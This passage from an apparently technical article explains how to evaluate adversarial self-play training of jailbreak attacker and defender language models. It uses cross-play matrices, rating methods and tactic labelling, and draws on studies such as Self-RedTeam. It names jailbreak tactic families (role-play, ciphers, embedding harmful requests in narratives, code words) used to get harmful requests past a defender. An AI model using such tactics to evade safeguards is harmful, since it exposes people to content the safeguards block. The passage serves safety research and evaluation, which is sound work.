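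The end dates depend on how small a change the tests could detect. With only five runs of each algorithm, the last significant differences were between robots 40,000 to 80,000 generations apart. Predators may have kept improving after generation 80,000, but too slowly for the tests to detect. So many separate tests will also produce a few false positives, and the isolated significant result for the plain algorithm's prey at generation 80,000 may be one. The contrast between the plain algorithm and the other two is much more certain than any of the dates.

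All these opponents came from the same run as the robots they tested. Miconi and Channon argue that even a complete record of one run cannot establish that its players are good in general, because both sides share a history. In the climbing run, the attackers might only be getting better at one kind of role-play, and the defenders at spotting it. The whole matrix would then show steady progress, even though an attack written in cipher might beat every defender in it. Nolfi and Floreano's archive-trained robots, which often lost to robots trained without an archive, may be an example of progress that didn't carry over to opponents from outside the run.

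The remedy is to test the attackers from one run against the defenders from another, independent run. If attackers keep improving against defenders they have never influenced, it is much less likely that the two sides of each run are adapting only to each other. Simione and Nolfi made a related comparison between algorithms. Their standard predators did better against the final prey of the other two algorithms than against standard prey, and their standard prey did better against the other algorithms' predators than against standard predators. Both sides of the standard runs were therefore strong when measured against outside opponents. Independent runs can still share a blind spot, though, especially if they start from the same language model and use the same requests and judge.

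Testing against a fixed panel of opponents takes less computation than another training run, and is equivalent to keeping a few columns of the matrix. Chong and colleagues used a fixed panel for their negotiating prompts, and passed a run only if its final average beat the best starting prompt. No run passed when a language model completely rewrote old prompts to produce new ones, but every run passed when it kept the old prompt and added material from a rival's play. A panel is useful only while it is hard to beat, because two attackers that always succeed against it will look equally good.

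### Measuring while training continues

Building a matrix normally requires extra matches after training, but training against saved opponents provides some of the comparisons during training. In CoER, 40% of the tasks with an attack pair the current attacker with the current defender. Another 25% pair a saved attacker with the current defender, and 25% pair the current attacker with a saved defender. The remaining 10% use fixed attack templates.

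Zhang and colleagues computed two running measures from the log of one run, which has about 125,000 valid records. Both use an ASR that counts only tasks in which the defender reached a place where the attacker could plant text. The attacker's measure is the current attacker's ASR minus the saved attackers' ASR, both against the current defender. It rose from −1.77 points in the first third of the log to +7.62 in the last third. The defender's measure is the current attacker's ASR against saved defenders minus its ASR against the current defender. It fell from +5.52 points in the first third to +4.33 in the last.

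It looks as if the attacker started out no better than its predecessors and later clearly outperformed them, while the defender kept a steady lead over its own predecessors. Zhang and colleagues warn against reading the figures as strength against a fixed opponent. The tasks and opponents both changed during training, so the figures describe the pressure each side was under.

The invented runs show how much the choice of saved opponents can affect the measure. If the archive holds attackers from one checkpoint ago, the attacker's measure is +10 points throughout the climbing run. If they are from two checkpoints ago, the measure rises to +20, although the attacker is learning no faster. In the cycling run, the measure is +30 with attackers from one checkpoint ago, −30 with those from two checkpoints ago, and zero with those from three. CoER replaces its saved opponents during training and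 favours those that have earned high rewards, so their age and quality both vary. A change in the measure is a good reason to run a proper cross-play test, but it cannot replace one.

Zhang and colleagues tested six frozen attackers against six frozen defenders. Against the original defender, the attack success rate was 38.8% for an untrained attacker, 49.6% after the attacker had learned from examples and 65.7% after co-training, so the attacker did become stronger against a fixed opponent. But the attackers ranked differently against different defenders, and none exceeded 0.5% against the final defender. The paper doesn't report how many attempts each rate is based on, so readers can't judge how much of the change in ranking is noise.

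A training log can make an improving defender look as if it is getting worse. In the same study, the ASR rose from 29% to 40% between the first and last quarters of the log, and the defender's reward fell from about 0.30 to 0.19. But in the tests described earlier, co-training cut the success rate of an attacker with frozen weights from 41% to 26%. Most likely, the defender improved and the attacker it trained against improved faster.

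### Noise and cost

Each cell of a matrix is an estimate. If the true ASR is p and the n attempts are independent, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

With 200 attempts at an ASR of 40%, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points. The difference between two such cells has a standard error of about 4.9 points, so even the 10-point steps of the climbing run would be barely distinguishable. A matrix with 20 checkpoints on each side has 400 cells and needs 80,000 attempts at 200 per cell. Even then, about 20 cells would miss their true value by more than 7 points by chance. A trend across many cells is therefore far better evidence than one surprising cell.

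Attempts are often not independent. A team might get its 200 attempts by trying 50 requests four times each, and some requests are harder to refuse than others. With m attempts per request and a correlation of ρ between them, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If ρ is 0.5, four attempts per request raise the standard error from 3.5 to 5.5 points. Using the same requests in every cell helps, because an unusually easy set then raises all the scores and affects the differences less. More attempts can't make up for having only one training run, since another run might have gone differently.

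The simplest way to reduce the total number of attempts is to make fewer per cell and average over many cells. At 20 attempts per cell, the 400 cells need only 8,000. A single cell then has a standard error of 11 points, which makes it too imprecise to be much use alone. The standard error falls to about 2.5 points for the average of the 19 cells just below the diagonal, and to about 2.4 for the average of a full row or column. Averaging a band of cells at the same distance from the diagonal suits regular cycles like the one in the example. It would blur an irregular cycle of the kind that Cartlidge and Bullock studied, because the same distance would correspond to different shifts in the cycle at different times.

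Developers can also leave cells out. Miconi and Channon used only every tenth generation, which reduced the matrix for 500 generations to 50 by 50 and the number of matches by a factor of 100. They argue that this loses only short-term detail and makes the larger patterns easier to see. But evenly spaced checkpoints can hide a cycle. If developers kept only every third checkpoint of the cycling run, every cell would be 40%, as if neither side had learned anything. Uneven gaps between checkpoints make this much less likely.

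Developers can also reduce the number of attempts by keeping all 20 checkpoints but testing only pairs that are 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 checkpoints apart. This leaves 158 cells, or 3,160 attempts at 20 per cell, and covers both short and long gaps. In the cycling run, attackers 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 checkpoints ahead of the defender would have ASRs of 70%, 10%, 70%, 10% and 70%, a pattern unlikely to be mistaken for progress. To follow individual checkpoints more closely, developers can test all 20 attackers against an early, a middle and a late defender, and all 20 defenders against an early, a middle and a late attacker. That takes 111 cells, or 22,200 attempts at 200 per cell.

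A small first pass can also show where to use the remaining attempts, for instance where the values in one column suddenly fall. Those cells need new attempts, judged without the old ones, because developers will have picked them for looking extreme, and some will have looked extreme only by luck.

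## What do ratings such as Elo hide, and what summarises the comparisons better?

A cross-play matrix with 20 checkpoints on each side has 400 cells, too many to read one by one. A rating reduces them to one number per checkpoint. This works if training has mostly added skill, but it can be badly misleading if results depend on the particular matchup.

### One number per player

Arpad Elo devised his rating system for chess. If players i and j have ratings Rᵢ and Rⱼ, the expected score of player i is

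E = 1/(1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

Equal ratings predict 50%, a lead of 100 points predicts 64%, and a lead of 400 predicts 91%. After each game, the rating changes to

new Rᵢ = Rᵢ + K(S − E)

where S is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains* (2025) rates language-model agents this way, with K = 32 and a starting rating of 1200, so the winner of the first game gains 16 points. The newer systems Glicko and TrueSkill also assume a single number per player, as *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) points out. The Bradley–Terry model, which is common in language-model leaderboards, uses the same formula for E but fits all the ratings to all the games at once, so the order of the games doesn't matter.

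A rating also depends on which opponents were used to measure it. *CHSM8* (2026) rated chess programs by their scores against a single opponent, Stockfish, set to play at a rating of 2000 by making deliberate mistakes. One version of CHSM8 was rated 1890, below two rivals at 2001 and 2021. These ratings imply that it would score about a third of the points against each rival, but it beat them with 57.5% and 56.1%. The researchers therefore also fitted a Bradley–Terry model to all 64,746 games among 20 players.

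Using more opponents doesn't help with a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80% of the time. Each player scores 50% overall, so all three get the same rating, and Elo predicts 50% for every match. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proves that fitted Elo ratings only have to reproduce each player's total score. Many different tables of win rates share the same totals.

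Elo assumes a symmetric game, but developers can adapt it by rating attackers and defenders on one scale and matching attackers only against defenders. The expected ASR then depends on the attacker's rating minus the defender's. If developers keep one rating each for the current attacker and defender, and update them only from matches between the two, the 40% ASR in both invented runs puts the defender about 70 points ahead throughout, which is as uninformative as the flat training curve. The ratings can show progress only if the matches include older opponents.

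### Separating skill from match-ups

Balduzzi and colleagues split a table of results into a part that ratings can explain and a part they can't. Let pᵢⱼ be the probability that i beats j, and convert it to log-odds:

Aᵢⱼ = ln(pᵢⱼ/pⱼᵢ)

The skill of player i, written rᵢ, is the average of Aᵢⱼ over all players j. What remains is the match-up effect:

remainder = Aᵢⱼ − (rᵢ − rⱼ)

Mathematicians call this a Hodge decomposition. Elo can reproduce the whole table only if Aᵢⱼ + Aⱼₖ + Aₖᵢ is zero for every three players. In the 80% cycle this sum is 3 ln 4, or about 4.2.

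To predict matches that involve cycles, Balduzzi and colleagues give each player two further numbers, c and d. The predicted log-odds become

rᵢ − rⱼ + cᵢdⱼ − dᵢcⱼ

They tested this multidimensional Elo on seven versions of AlphaGo and another Go program, Zen. Three of the eight formed a cycle:

| Match | Actual win rate | Elo's prediction | With two further numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo with value network beats AlphaGo with policy network | 70% | 41% | 72% |
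| AlphaGo with policy network beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats AlphaGo with value network | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo gives the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. The comparison shows that the extra numbers can describe a cycle, but a model with more numbers will usually fit the same data better anyway.

An attacker-defender matrix has no matches between two attackers, so the split takes a different form:

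ASR of attacker t against defender s = μ + aₜ − dₛ + eₜₛ

Here μ is the average of the whole matrix, aₜ is attacker t's row average minus μ, and dₛ is μ minus defender s's column average. A high aₜ means a strong attacker, and a high dₛ means a strong defender. The remainder eₜₛ is what the two strengths don't explain.

In the climbing run, μ is 40%, and both a and d rise from −20 to +20 points over the five checkpoints. Attacker 5 against defender 1 should therefore have an ASR of 40 + 20 + 20 = 80%, which matches the matrix. Every other cell also fits, so there is no remainder.

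For the cycling run, take the first three checkpoints on each side, which make up one full cycle. Every row and column averages 40%, so all the attackers are rated equal and so are all the defenders. The remainder contains everything else:

| Remainder, in points | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 0 | −30 | +30 |
| Attacker 2 | +30 | 0 | −30 |
| Attacker 3 | −30 | +30 | 0 |

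A singular value decomposition can show structure in the remainder by splitting it into a sum of patterns. Each pattern has one number for every attacker and one for every defender. Its contribution to a cell is the product of those two numbers and the pattern's size, called its singular value. In the two-tactic game with role-play and ciphers, the remainder is 20 points up or down in each cell, and a single pattern of size 40 describes it. The three-checkpoint cycle needs two patterns of equal size, about 52. If we plot each attacker using its numbers in these two patterns as coordinates, the attackers lie evenly spaced on a circle. In a longer run, checkpoints that keep moving round such a circle would be good evidence of cycling.

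A remainder doesn't always mean there is a cycle. Suppose a weak and a strong attacker succeed 10% and 50% of the time against an early defender, and 0% and 5% of the time against a late one. The stronger attacker is better against both, but its lead shrinks from 40 percentage points to 5 because success rates can't go below zero. Adding and subtracting fixed strengths can't reproduce that change. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) makes the general point that a game can have a consistent order of strength without fitting Elo's formula. The fit also depends on the scale, since the climbing run fits perfectly in percentage points but not in log-odds. Developers should therefore check whether the order of the attackers reverses from one defender to another. It does in the cycling run, where attacker 2 does better than attacker 3 against defender 1 but worse against defender 2.

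### Nash averaging

A plain average gives every opponent equal weight, even one that nobody would choose to play. Nash averaging, also from Balduzzi and colleagues, takes the weights from an equilibrium of a game. In the symmetric version, two imaginary players each choose a mix of agents from the table to try to beat the other's mix. An agent's rating is its average log-odds of winning against the equilibrium mix.

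With two roles, one imaginary player mixes attackers to raise the ASR and the other mixes defenders to lower it. If p and q are their equilibrium mixes, the ratings are

attacker t: the sum over defenders s of qₛ × ASRₜₛ

defender s: the sum over attackers t of pₜ × ASRₜₛ

A low figure is good for a defender. The method works only if the two sides' interests are exactly opposed, but the game doesn't have to be symmetric.

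In the climbing run, attacker 5 and defender 5 get all the weight. Each attacker's rating is therefore its ASR against defender 5. The attackers' ratings rise from 0% to 40%, and the defenders' ratings fall from 80% to 40%. In the three-checkpoint cycling run, every checkpoint gets a third of the weight and a rating of 40%.

All checkpoints that have weight in the equilibrium are tied, because the imaginary player would otherwise drop the weaker ones. Balduzzi and colleagues found such a tie when they re-evaluated 20 agents on 54 Atari games. Human players tied with the best agents, although many agents' reported scores were above the human level. The equilibrium gave most weight to games that were hard for the agents. This weighting is useful for finding weaknesses, but it is a poor guide to performance on a typical game.

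### α-Rank

Equilibrium weights describe how two ideal players would mix their checkpoints. Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, ask instead which checkpoints would stay in use if players kept switching to whatever worked better. Imagine a population of m attackers that all use the same checkpoint, and a population of m defenders that do the same. Occasionally one member tries a different checkpoint. If its payoff is higher than the others' by Δ, that checkpoint takes over its population with probability

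(1 − e^(−αΔ))/(1 − e^(−mαΔ))

or 1/m if Δ is zero. The number α sets how strongly payoffs affect the outcome. When it is large, improvements nearly always spread and changes for the worse almost never do. The score of each pair of checkpoints is the share of time that the two populations spend using it in the long run. Omidshafiei and colleagues recommend raising α until the ranking stops changing.

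α-Rank works with one population for a symmetric game and with several for different roles. The payoffs don't have to be opposed, so a defender's payoff could include its helpfulness. In the climbing run, the populations end up at attacker 5 and defender 5 and stay there. In the three-checkpoint cycling run, they spend a ninth of the time at each of the nine pairs.

α-Rank scores don't show how often to play each checkpoint in a mix. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with unequal payoffs, the equilibrium plays the three moves 1/16, 5/8 and 5/16 of the time, while α-Rank gives each move a score of 1/3. The scores are equal because each move can still displace another, and when α is large, the size of the advantage doesn't matter.

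Omidshafiei and colleagues also ranked 56 checkpoints from one AlphaZero chess run. The last checkpoint came first with a score of 0.39, but one from 86.4% of the way through training came fifth, ahead of several later ones. When they repeated the ranking at successive points in training, some older checkpoints dropped out and later returned, under both α-Rank and Nash averaging. An older checkpoint can become useful again when new opponents appear, even in a run in which play mostly improved. Some of these returns may be noise, because small differences in win rate can change both rankings.

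### Comparing whole archives

If no single checkpoint is best, developers can ask whether the collection as a whole has improved. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, define relative population performance as the expected result when two populations play each other, each using its equilibrium mix. If p and q are those mixes and Aᵢⱼ is the payoff to member i of one population against member j of the other, it is

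v = the sum over all i and j of pᵢ × Aᵢⱼ × qⱼ

The definition assumes a symmetric game, but the same calculation works for a set of attackers against a set of defenders, with ASRs as the payoffs. The result is the ASR that the attackers can guarantee by choosing the best mix. Here are the values when the attackers' archive grows and all five defenders are available:

| Attackers in the archive | Climbing run | Cycling run |
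|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 10% |
| 1 and 2 | 10% | 30% |
| 1 to 3 | 20% | 40% |
| 1 to 4 | 30% | 40% |
| 1 to 5 | 40% | 40% |

Every new attacker adds ten points in the climbing run, but in the cycling run the value stops rising after one full cycle, because attackers 4 and 5 only repeat what attackers 1 and 2 could do.

The value describes the archive as a whole rather than the latest model. In the cycling run, a mixture of the defenders can hold the attackers to a 40% win rate, but defender 5 alone loses to attacker 3 70% of the time. An archive's value also can't fall when new members join, so you can't use it to detect that the latest checkpoint has forgotten something.

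Relative performance can also miss differences in skill. Two sets of rock-paper-scissors players might differ only in how reliably they win, one set 90% of the time and the other 60%. Both sets can guarantee a draw, so their relative performance is zero. But against an opponent that only plays rock, the more reliable set does much better.

### Copies, gaps and noise

Training saves many nearly identical checkpoints, and these copies distort simple ratings. If a second copy of C joins the 80% cycle, B gains another opponent it usually beats and A gains another it usually loses to. Elo then rates B about 106 points above A and predicts that B will beat A 65% of the time, when the true figure is 20%.

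The five-checkpoint cycling run has the same problem, since its last two checkpoints on each side are copies of the first two. The split therefore attributes a tenth of the variation to differences in skill that don't exist. Nash averaging still rates every checkpoint at 40%, because it chooses the equilibrium that spreads weight most evenly, so copies share the weight of the original. α-Rank is less robust to copies. With a large α, attackers 2 and 5, which are copies of each other, together get 46% of the weight instead of a third, because the populations have two ways to switch to that strategy.

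Missing checkpoints are harder to deal with. With only the first two checkpoints on each side, the cycling run looks like this:

| Cycling run | Defender 1 | Defender 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 40% | 10% |
| Attacker 2 | 70% | 40% |

Attacker strength and defender strength fully explain these four cells. With only two checkpoints, these results would look like progress under every method here, just as someone who had seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper always wins. The cycle becomes visible only when the third checkpoint is added.

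Missing matches can also bias the averages. Suppose the climbing run's attacker 1 had played only defenders 1 and 2, and attacker 5 only defenders 4 and 5. Their averages would be 35% and 45%, although attacker 5 is 40 points better against any given defender. Training logs have this bias because models mostly play opponents from about the same stage of training. Fitting all the strengths together corrects the bias if enough matches link the checkpoints and match-up effects are small. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) presents an estimator for sparse results that may contain cycles. On StarCraft II and tennis data, the estimator predicted better than standard models where cycles mattered, and still predicted well where they didn't.

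Noise creates a remainder even when there are no match-up effects. With 200 attempts per cell, a 20-by-20 matrix will have a largest singular value of about 30 points from sampling error alone. A real effect of 1.5 points in every cell could produce one just as large. Developers can split each cell's attempts in half and compute the remainder for each half, since real match-up effects should appear in both.

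Equilibrium weights are especially unstable. If two attackers have ASRs of 40% and 40.5% against the only defender, the second gets all the weight under both Nash averaging and α-Rank. Their Nash ratings differ by only half a point, so the ratings are safer to report than the weights. But ratings can jump too. In an example from Balduzzi and colleagues (2018), a tiny change in a three-player table moves the equilibrium from an even mix of two players to one player alone, and the third player's rating falls from even odds to roughly an 18% chance of winning.

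The value of a whole matrix is steadier because it is the same at every equilibrium, and its error can't exceed the largest error in any cell. Developers can avoid favouring checkpoints that were merely lucky by using half of the attempts to choose the mixes and the other half to compute the value.

### Ratings for language models

Some recent results with language models give no reason to abandon Elo. In *Game Arena* (2026), language models played 31,472 games of Werewolf, a game of hidden roles and persuasion. The head-to-head results contained no cycles, and Elo produced the same ranking as two voting methods. *Game Arena* also resampled the games 1,000 times to see how much the scores depended on chance.

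*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found more variety than a single ranking shows. It extends Nash averaging to games with more than two players and payoffs that aren't opposed, where Nash equilibria are hard to compute and may not be unique. The method uses a looser kind of equilibrium, in which a coordinator may draw the players' choices jointly and no player gains by committing in advance to one fixed choice. A model's rating is what a player would gain or lose by always choosing that model. Adding copies of a model doesn't change the ratings, and with two opposed players they match those from Nash averaging, apart from a constant.

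They applied it to 2024 results from LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks. In their game, two players choose models and a third chooses tasks that separate them. Four models with different strengths tied for first place. For instance, GPT-4o was good at word-connection puzzles and Gemini 1.5 Pro at summarising. Elo ratings ranked the models almost exactly as plain averages did. For attackers and defenders, this approach could include the defender's score on harmless requests without treating the game as zero-sum.

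*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) computes a separate equilibrium for each kind of prompt or task and corrects for comparisons missing from the data. It adds a penalty that makes the equilibrium unique and limits how much errors in the table can change it. However, copies may affect the result again, because a penalty that favours even mixes treats two copies differently from one. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) keeps the protection against copies and extends it to versions slightly worse than the original, which are common among saved checkpoints.

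Ma and colleagues also explain that combining people's votes can produce a cycle even when each person ranks three models consistently. Cycles may also come from the judge. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) cites evidence that language-model judges often prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, especially when the answers are close in quality. If a judge compares two answers directly, developers should therefore test it for cycles before attributing them to the players. An ASR avoids this problem when the judge scores each attack separately.

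### Which summary answers which question

The split into skill and remainder is the best place to start because it shows whether a single rating per checkpoint would miss anything important.

| Question | Summary | Attackers and defenders | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is likely to win the next match? | Elo or Bradley–Terry | Needs one scale for both roles | Can't represent cycles |
| How much of the result is skill, and how much depends on the match-up? | Skill-and-remainder split | Use row and column effects | Copies and noise distort it |
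| Who holds up against the strongest mix of opponents? | Nash averaging | Works directly if payoffs are opposed | Ratings can jump after small changes |
| Which checkpoints would stay in use if both sides kept switching? | α-Rank | Use one population per role | Depends on copies and on the sign of tiny differences |
| Has the archive gained anything that its old members lacked? | Relative population performance | Use the equilibrium ASR | Doesn't rate the latest checkpoint |

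## How can the tactics themselves be tracked?

Cross-play matrices and ratings record who won, but not how. An attacker that has switched from role-play to ciphers may get the same results as one that has only become better at role-play. To tell the two apart, developers have to label the tactics each checkpoint uses and count how often each one appears. In hide-and-seek, the simulator could count moved and locked boxes, but attacks written in ordinary language need a labelling scheme.

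### From transcripts to counts

Training transcripts are the easiest to collect, but their requests change from step to step, and different requests suit different tactics. MAGIC's tactic log uses training attacks, so part of any change in the log may reflect changes in the requests.

It is safer to give every checkpoint the same probe tasks, as Tava did with the 26 harmful requests described earlier. Eight attacks per request, with the same sampling settings, make 208 comparable attacks per checkpoint. If the attacker can read the defender's replies during an attack, the defender has to stay the same too, because the same attacker may use different tactics against weak and strong defenders.

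A labelling scheme is a list of tactics, each with a definition and an example. A person or a language model matches each attack to the list. For MAGIC, Wen and colleagues gave their labelling model both the original request and the attacker's version, and told it to classify the technique and ignore the subject. The model had to quote evidence from the attack for every label and state its confidence. If it was highly confident that an attack used two tactics, such as role-play and translation, it could combine their labels into one.

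The list also needs an "other" class, because training may produce tactics that nobody expected. Tava's program puts an attack in this class when its similarity to every description is below 0.25. MAGIC has a class called "none of these", but it also includes refusals, irrelevant text and failed rewrites, so a new tactic could go unnoticed among them. Separate classes for "other" and "not an attack" would avoid this. When "other" starts to grow, someone should read what is in it and, if there is a new tactic, add a label and relabel every checkpoint.

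Before trusting a model's labels, developers should have two people label a sample independently, then compare the people with each other and with the model. Raw agreement is a poor guide when one tactic dominates. If two labellers each use three labels 80%, 10% and 10% of the time, they will agree on 66% of attacks by chance alone. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

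Observed agreement of 80% then gives a kappa of only 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

The labeller must also stay the same. If the developers update the labelling model halfway through a run, the tactics may seem to change when only the labels have. They can prevent this by labelling the attacks from all the checkpoints together at the end, in random order and with the checkpoint numbers hidden. Wen and colleagues ran their labeller at a temperature of 0.7, which adds randomness, so it might have labelled the same attack differently a second time. Such random errors usually make the mix of tactics look more even than it is.

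### Variety and distance

Let pₖ be the share of attacks that use tactic k. The entropy of the mix, and the effective number of tactics, are

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

effective number = e^H

If an attacker uses n tactics equally often, its effective number of tactics is n. If it uses three tactics with shares of 80%, 10% and 10%, H is 0.64 and the effective number is about 1.9, so its mix is about as varied as an even split between two tactics.

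The effective number describes one checkpoint at a time, so it can miss a complete change of tactics. An attacker that goes from 80% role-play to 80% ciphers may have the same effective number before and after. The Jensen–Shannon distance compares two mixes directly. If P and Q are the mixes at two checkpoints and M is their average, it is

distance = √((H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q))/ln 2)

The distance is 0 if the mixes are identical and 1 if they have no tactic in common.

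Here is an invented attacker with 200 probe attacks per checkpoint:

| Checkpoint | Role-play | Cipher | Other | Effective number | Distance from previous checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 10% | 10% | 1.9 | |
| 2 | 78% | 12% | 10% | 2.0 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 80% | 10% | 10% | 1.9 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 20% | 70% | 10% | 2.2 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 10% | 80% | 10% | 1.9 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 10% | 80% | 10% | 1.9 | 0.00 |

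The effective number hardly changes, but the distance jumps to 0.57 at checkpoint 4. Sampling noise can't explain a jump that large, because two samples of 200 attacks from an unchanged attacker with this mix would be less than about 0.10 apart 95% of the time. The 0.12 at checkpoint 5 is harder to judge, because one of five comparisons can easily land slightly above 0.10 by chance.

Change-point detection uses the whole series instead of neighbouring pairs. For each possible split, it measures how much better two separate mixes fit the labels than a single mix does:

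G = 2[N × H(all) − N₁ × H(before) − N₂ × H(after)]

N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of attacks before and after the split, N is their total, and each H is the entropy of the pooled attacks. For splits after checkpoints 1 to 5, G is 136, 312, 650, 387 and 156, so the best place for a switch is between checkpoints 3 and 4.

Some split always fits best, even if nothing has changed, so the largest G needs a no-change baseline. Developers can build one by shuffling each request's attacks among the checkpoints, finding the largest G again, and repeating this a thousand times. Shuffling within each request matters because attacks on the same request tend to resemble each other. In the invented series, fewer than 5% of the shuffles would give a value above about 9. A slow drift can also produce a large G, so developers should still check the plotted shares for a sudden switch.

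### Measures that need no labels

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction, and the distance between them is 1 minus that similarity. Tava averages this distance over all pairs of attacks on the same request, then compares it with the untrained attacker:

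attack diversity retention = sum of average distances now/sum of average distances before training

Both sums run over the probe requests. A value of 0.75 means that a quarter of the original spread has gone.

A low value at one checkpoint may not last. In Tava's three runs, retention first fell below 0.75 at updates 12, 10 and 11, but one run then recovered from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates. Tava therefore dates the loss to the first of three successive checkpoints whose confidence intervals are entirely below 0.75, which gives updates 22, 22 and 20.

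Sampling the same checkpoint twice shows directly how noisy the measurements are. In the experiment that compared a learning defender with a frozen one, Tava drew two sets of attacks from each final attacker. In the first draw, retention was 0.55 for the attacker with a learning opponent and 0.52 for the attacker with a frozen one. In the second, it was 0.52 and 0.56. The ranking reversed even though neither attacker had trained between the draws.

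Embedding distances can also shrink because texts get longer. The average attack grew from 221 characters to between 311 and 418. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, the first attacker's retention rose from 0.55 to 0.68, so length explains some but not all of the apparent loss of variety.

Self-BLEU measures repeated wording. BLEU is a score, originally for machine translation, of how many short word sequences in a text also occur in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each attack against all the others and takes the average:

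Self-BLEU = (1/n) Σᵢ BLEU(attack i, all other attacks)

A high value means repetitive wording. Every checkpoint needs the same number of attacks, because a larger set offers more chances of a match.

Measures of wording can miss repetition that occurs in only one part of a text. Tava compared the three-word sequences in pairs of attacks and found that the overlap barely changed over training, because even the early attacks had few sequences in common. But the most common four-word opening began at most 16% of attacks at updates 7 to 11 and at least 83% at updates 21 to 24. The attacker had settled on a formula for starting its attacks, which had little effect on the averages over whole texts.

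Policy divergence compares two checkpoints without sampling complete attacks. Developers choose a fixed set of states, such as board positions or unfinished texts, and compare the probabilities that the two policies give to the next move or word:

divergence = average over states s of Σₐ π(a|s) ln[π(a|s)/π′(a|s)]

Here π is the later policy, π′ is the earlier one, and a ranges over the possible actions. The measure can detect small changes before they appear in a sample, but new wording can raise it as much as a new tactic. Tava recorded a related estimate, using training attacks instead of fixed states. In a run with a halved learning rate, the estimate stayed at or below 1.2 for 19 updates, though the attacks' spread had fallen by a quarter by then. In the run with a frozen defender, it reached 2,562 after two updates, when the attacks were still as varied as the untrained attacker's. Divergence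 is useful for choosing which checkpoints to read, but reading them is still necessary to tell whether the tactics have changed.

### Self-RedTeam's game and training curves

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) introduced Self-RedTeam in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. It is a good case for comparing these measures because they used several of them on the same kind of attacker.

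One language model plays both attacker and defender. As the attacker, it receives a harmful or harmless request, reasons in private and rewrites it. The new version should make a harmful request harder to recognise while keeping its intent, or make a harmless request look like an attack while keeping it harmless. As the defender, the model sees only the new version, reasons in private and replies.

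A classifier called WildGuard then labels whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. The defender earns reward for giving harmless replies, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The attacker receives the opposite reward. Liu and colleagues made this part of the reward zero-sum partly because they could prove that a defender at equilibrium is safe. They also reward both roles for following the required format, and the attacker for preserving the intent of the request.

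Training uses 26,000 requests, half of them harmful. The attacker rewrites half of each kind, and the rest go to the defender unchanged. Both roles update the shared weights at each of the 200 steps. In the full version, the model also trains on 30,000 ordinary examples to keep its conversational ability.

The training curves average three runs. During self-play, the defender does badly at first, then improves until nearly all its replies are harmless, and the attacker's success declines. An attacker trained against a fixed defender keeps a high success rate but becomes much worse at preserving the intent of the original request. Its success rate alone therefore overstates its ability, because some of its success comes from changing the task.

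Liu and colleagues also tracked Self-BLEU and embedding similarity on held-out requests. The self-play attacker's prompts stayed varied, while those of the attacker trained against a fixed defender became steadily more repetitive. That attacker kept turning unrelated requests into prompts about disinformation campaigns. The 2025 version of the paper reports a 21.8% advantage in embedding diversity for the self-play attacker. However, self-play without private reasoning produced the least varied attacks of all, so a learning defender was not enough to keep the attacks varied.

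### What the tactic labels add

In the version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o label about 250 attacks from steps 190 to 200 of each set-up, using a published list of 35 tactics.

| | Learning defender | Fixed defender |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the most common tactic | 29.8% | 86.3% |
| Entropy, in bits | 2.20 | 0.90 |
| Effective number of tactics | 4.6 | 1.9 |

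Against a fixed defender, the attacker's main tactic was to place the request in a detailed narrative. When the defender was also learning, the attacker toned down the wording in 29.8% of attacks, used a narrative in 27.6%, and implied the harm without stating it in 24.4%. Most of the rest used moral justifications or code words.

The effective number of tactics here is 2^H, where H is the entropy in bits (logarithms to base 2). This equals e^H when H is calculated with natural logarithms, so the results are on the same scale as those from the formula above. The published shares confirm that the unit is bits, since the self-play attacker's five most common tactics alone contribute 2.14 bits. Putting 2.20 into e^H by mistake would give 9.0 tactics instead of 4.6.

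The count also depends on how finely the list divides tactics. If the list had split narratives into two equally common kinds, the effective number would have risen from 1.9 to 3.4 for the attacker with a fixed defender and from 4.6 to 5.6 for the self-play attacker. The ratio between them would have fallen from 2.4 to 1.6. The count also depends on which requests are included. On harmless requests alone, the entropies of 2.29 and 1.71 bits correspond to 4.9 and 3.3 tactics. Without the extra chat training, self-play's effective number over all requests was 4.2.

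Liu and colleagues do not describe checking GPT-4o's labels against human ones. Even so, a gap between 30% and 86% is too large to be sampling error in 250 attacks, and only very lopsided labelling errors could produce it.

A measurement at one point in training can't show whether a learning defender prevents narrowing or only delays it. In Tava's experiment, retention after 12 updates was 0.89 with a learning defender and 0.50 with a frozen one, but after 24 updates the difference had almost disappeared (0.55 and 0.52). These are single runs with small defender updates. Self-RedTeam's embedding curves cover all 200 steps and show a lasting difference, but its tactic labels cover only the end.

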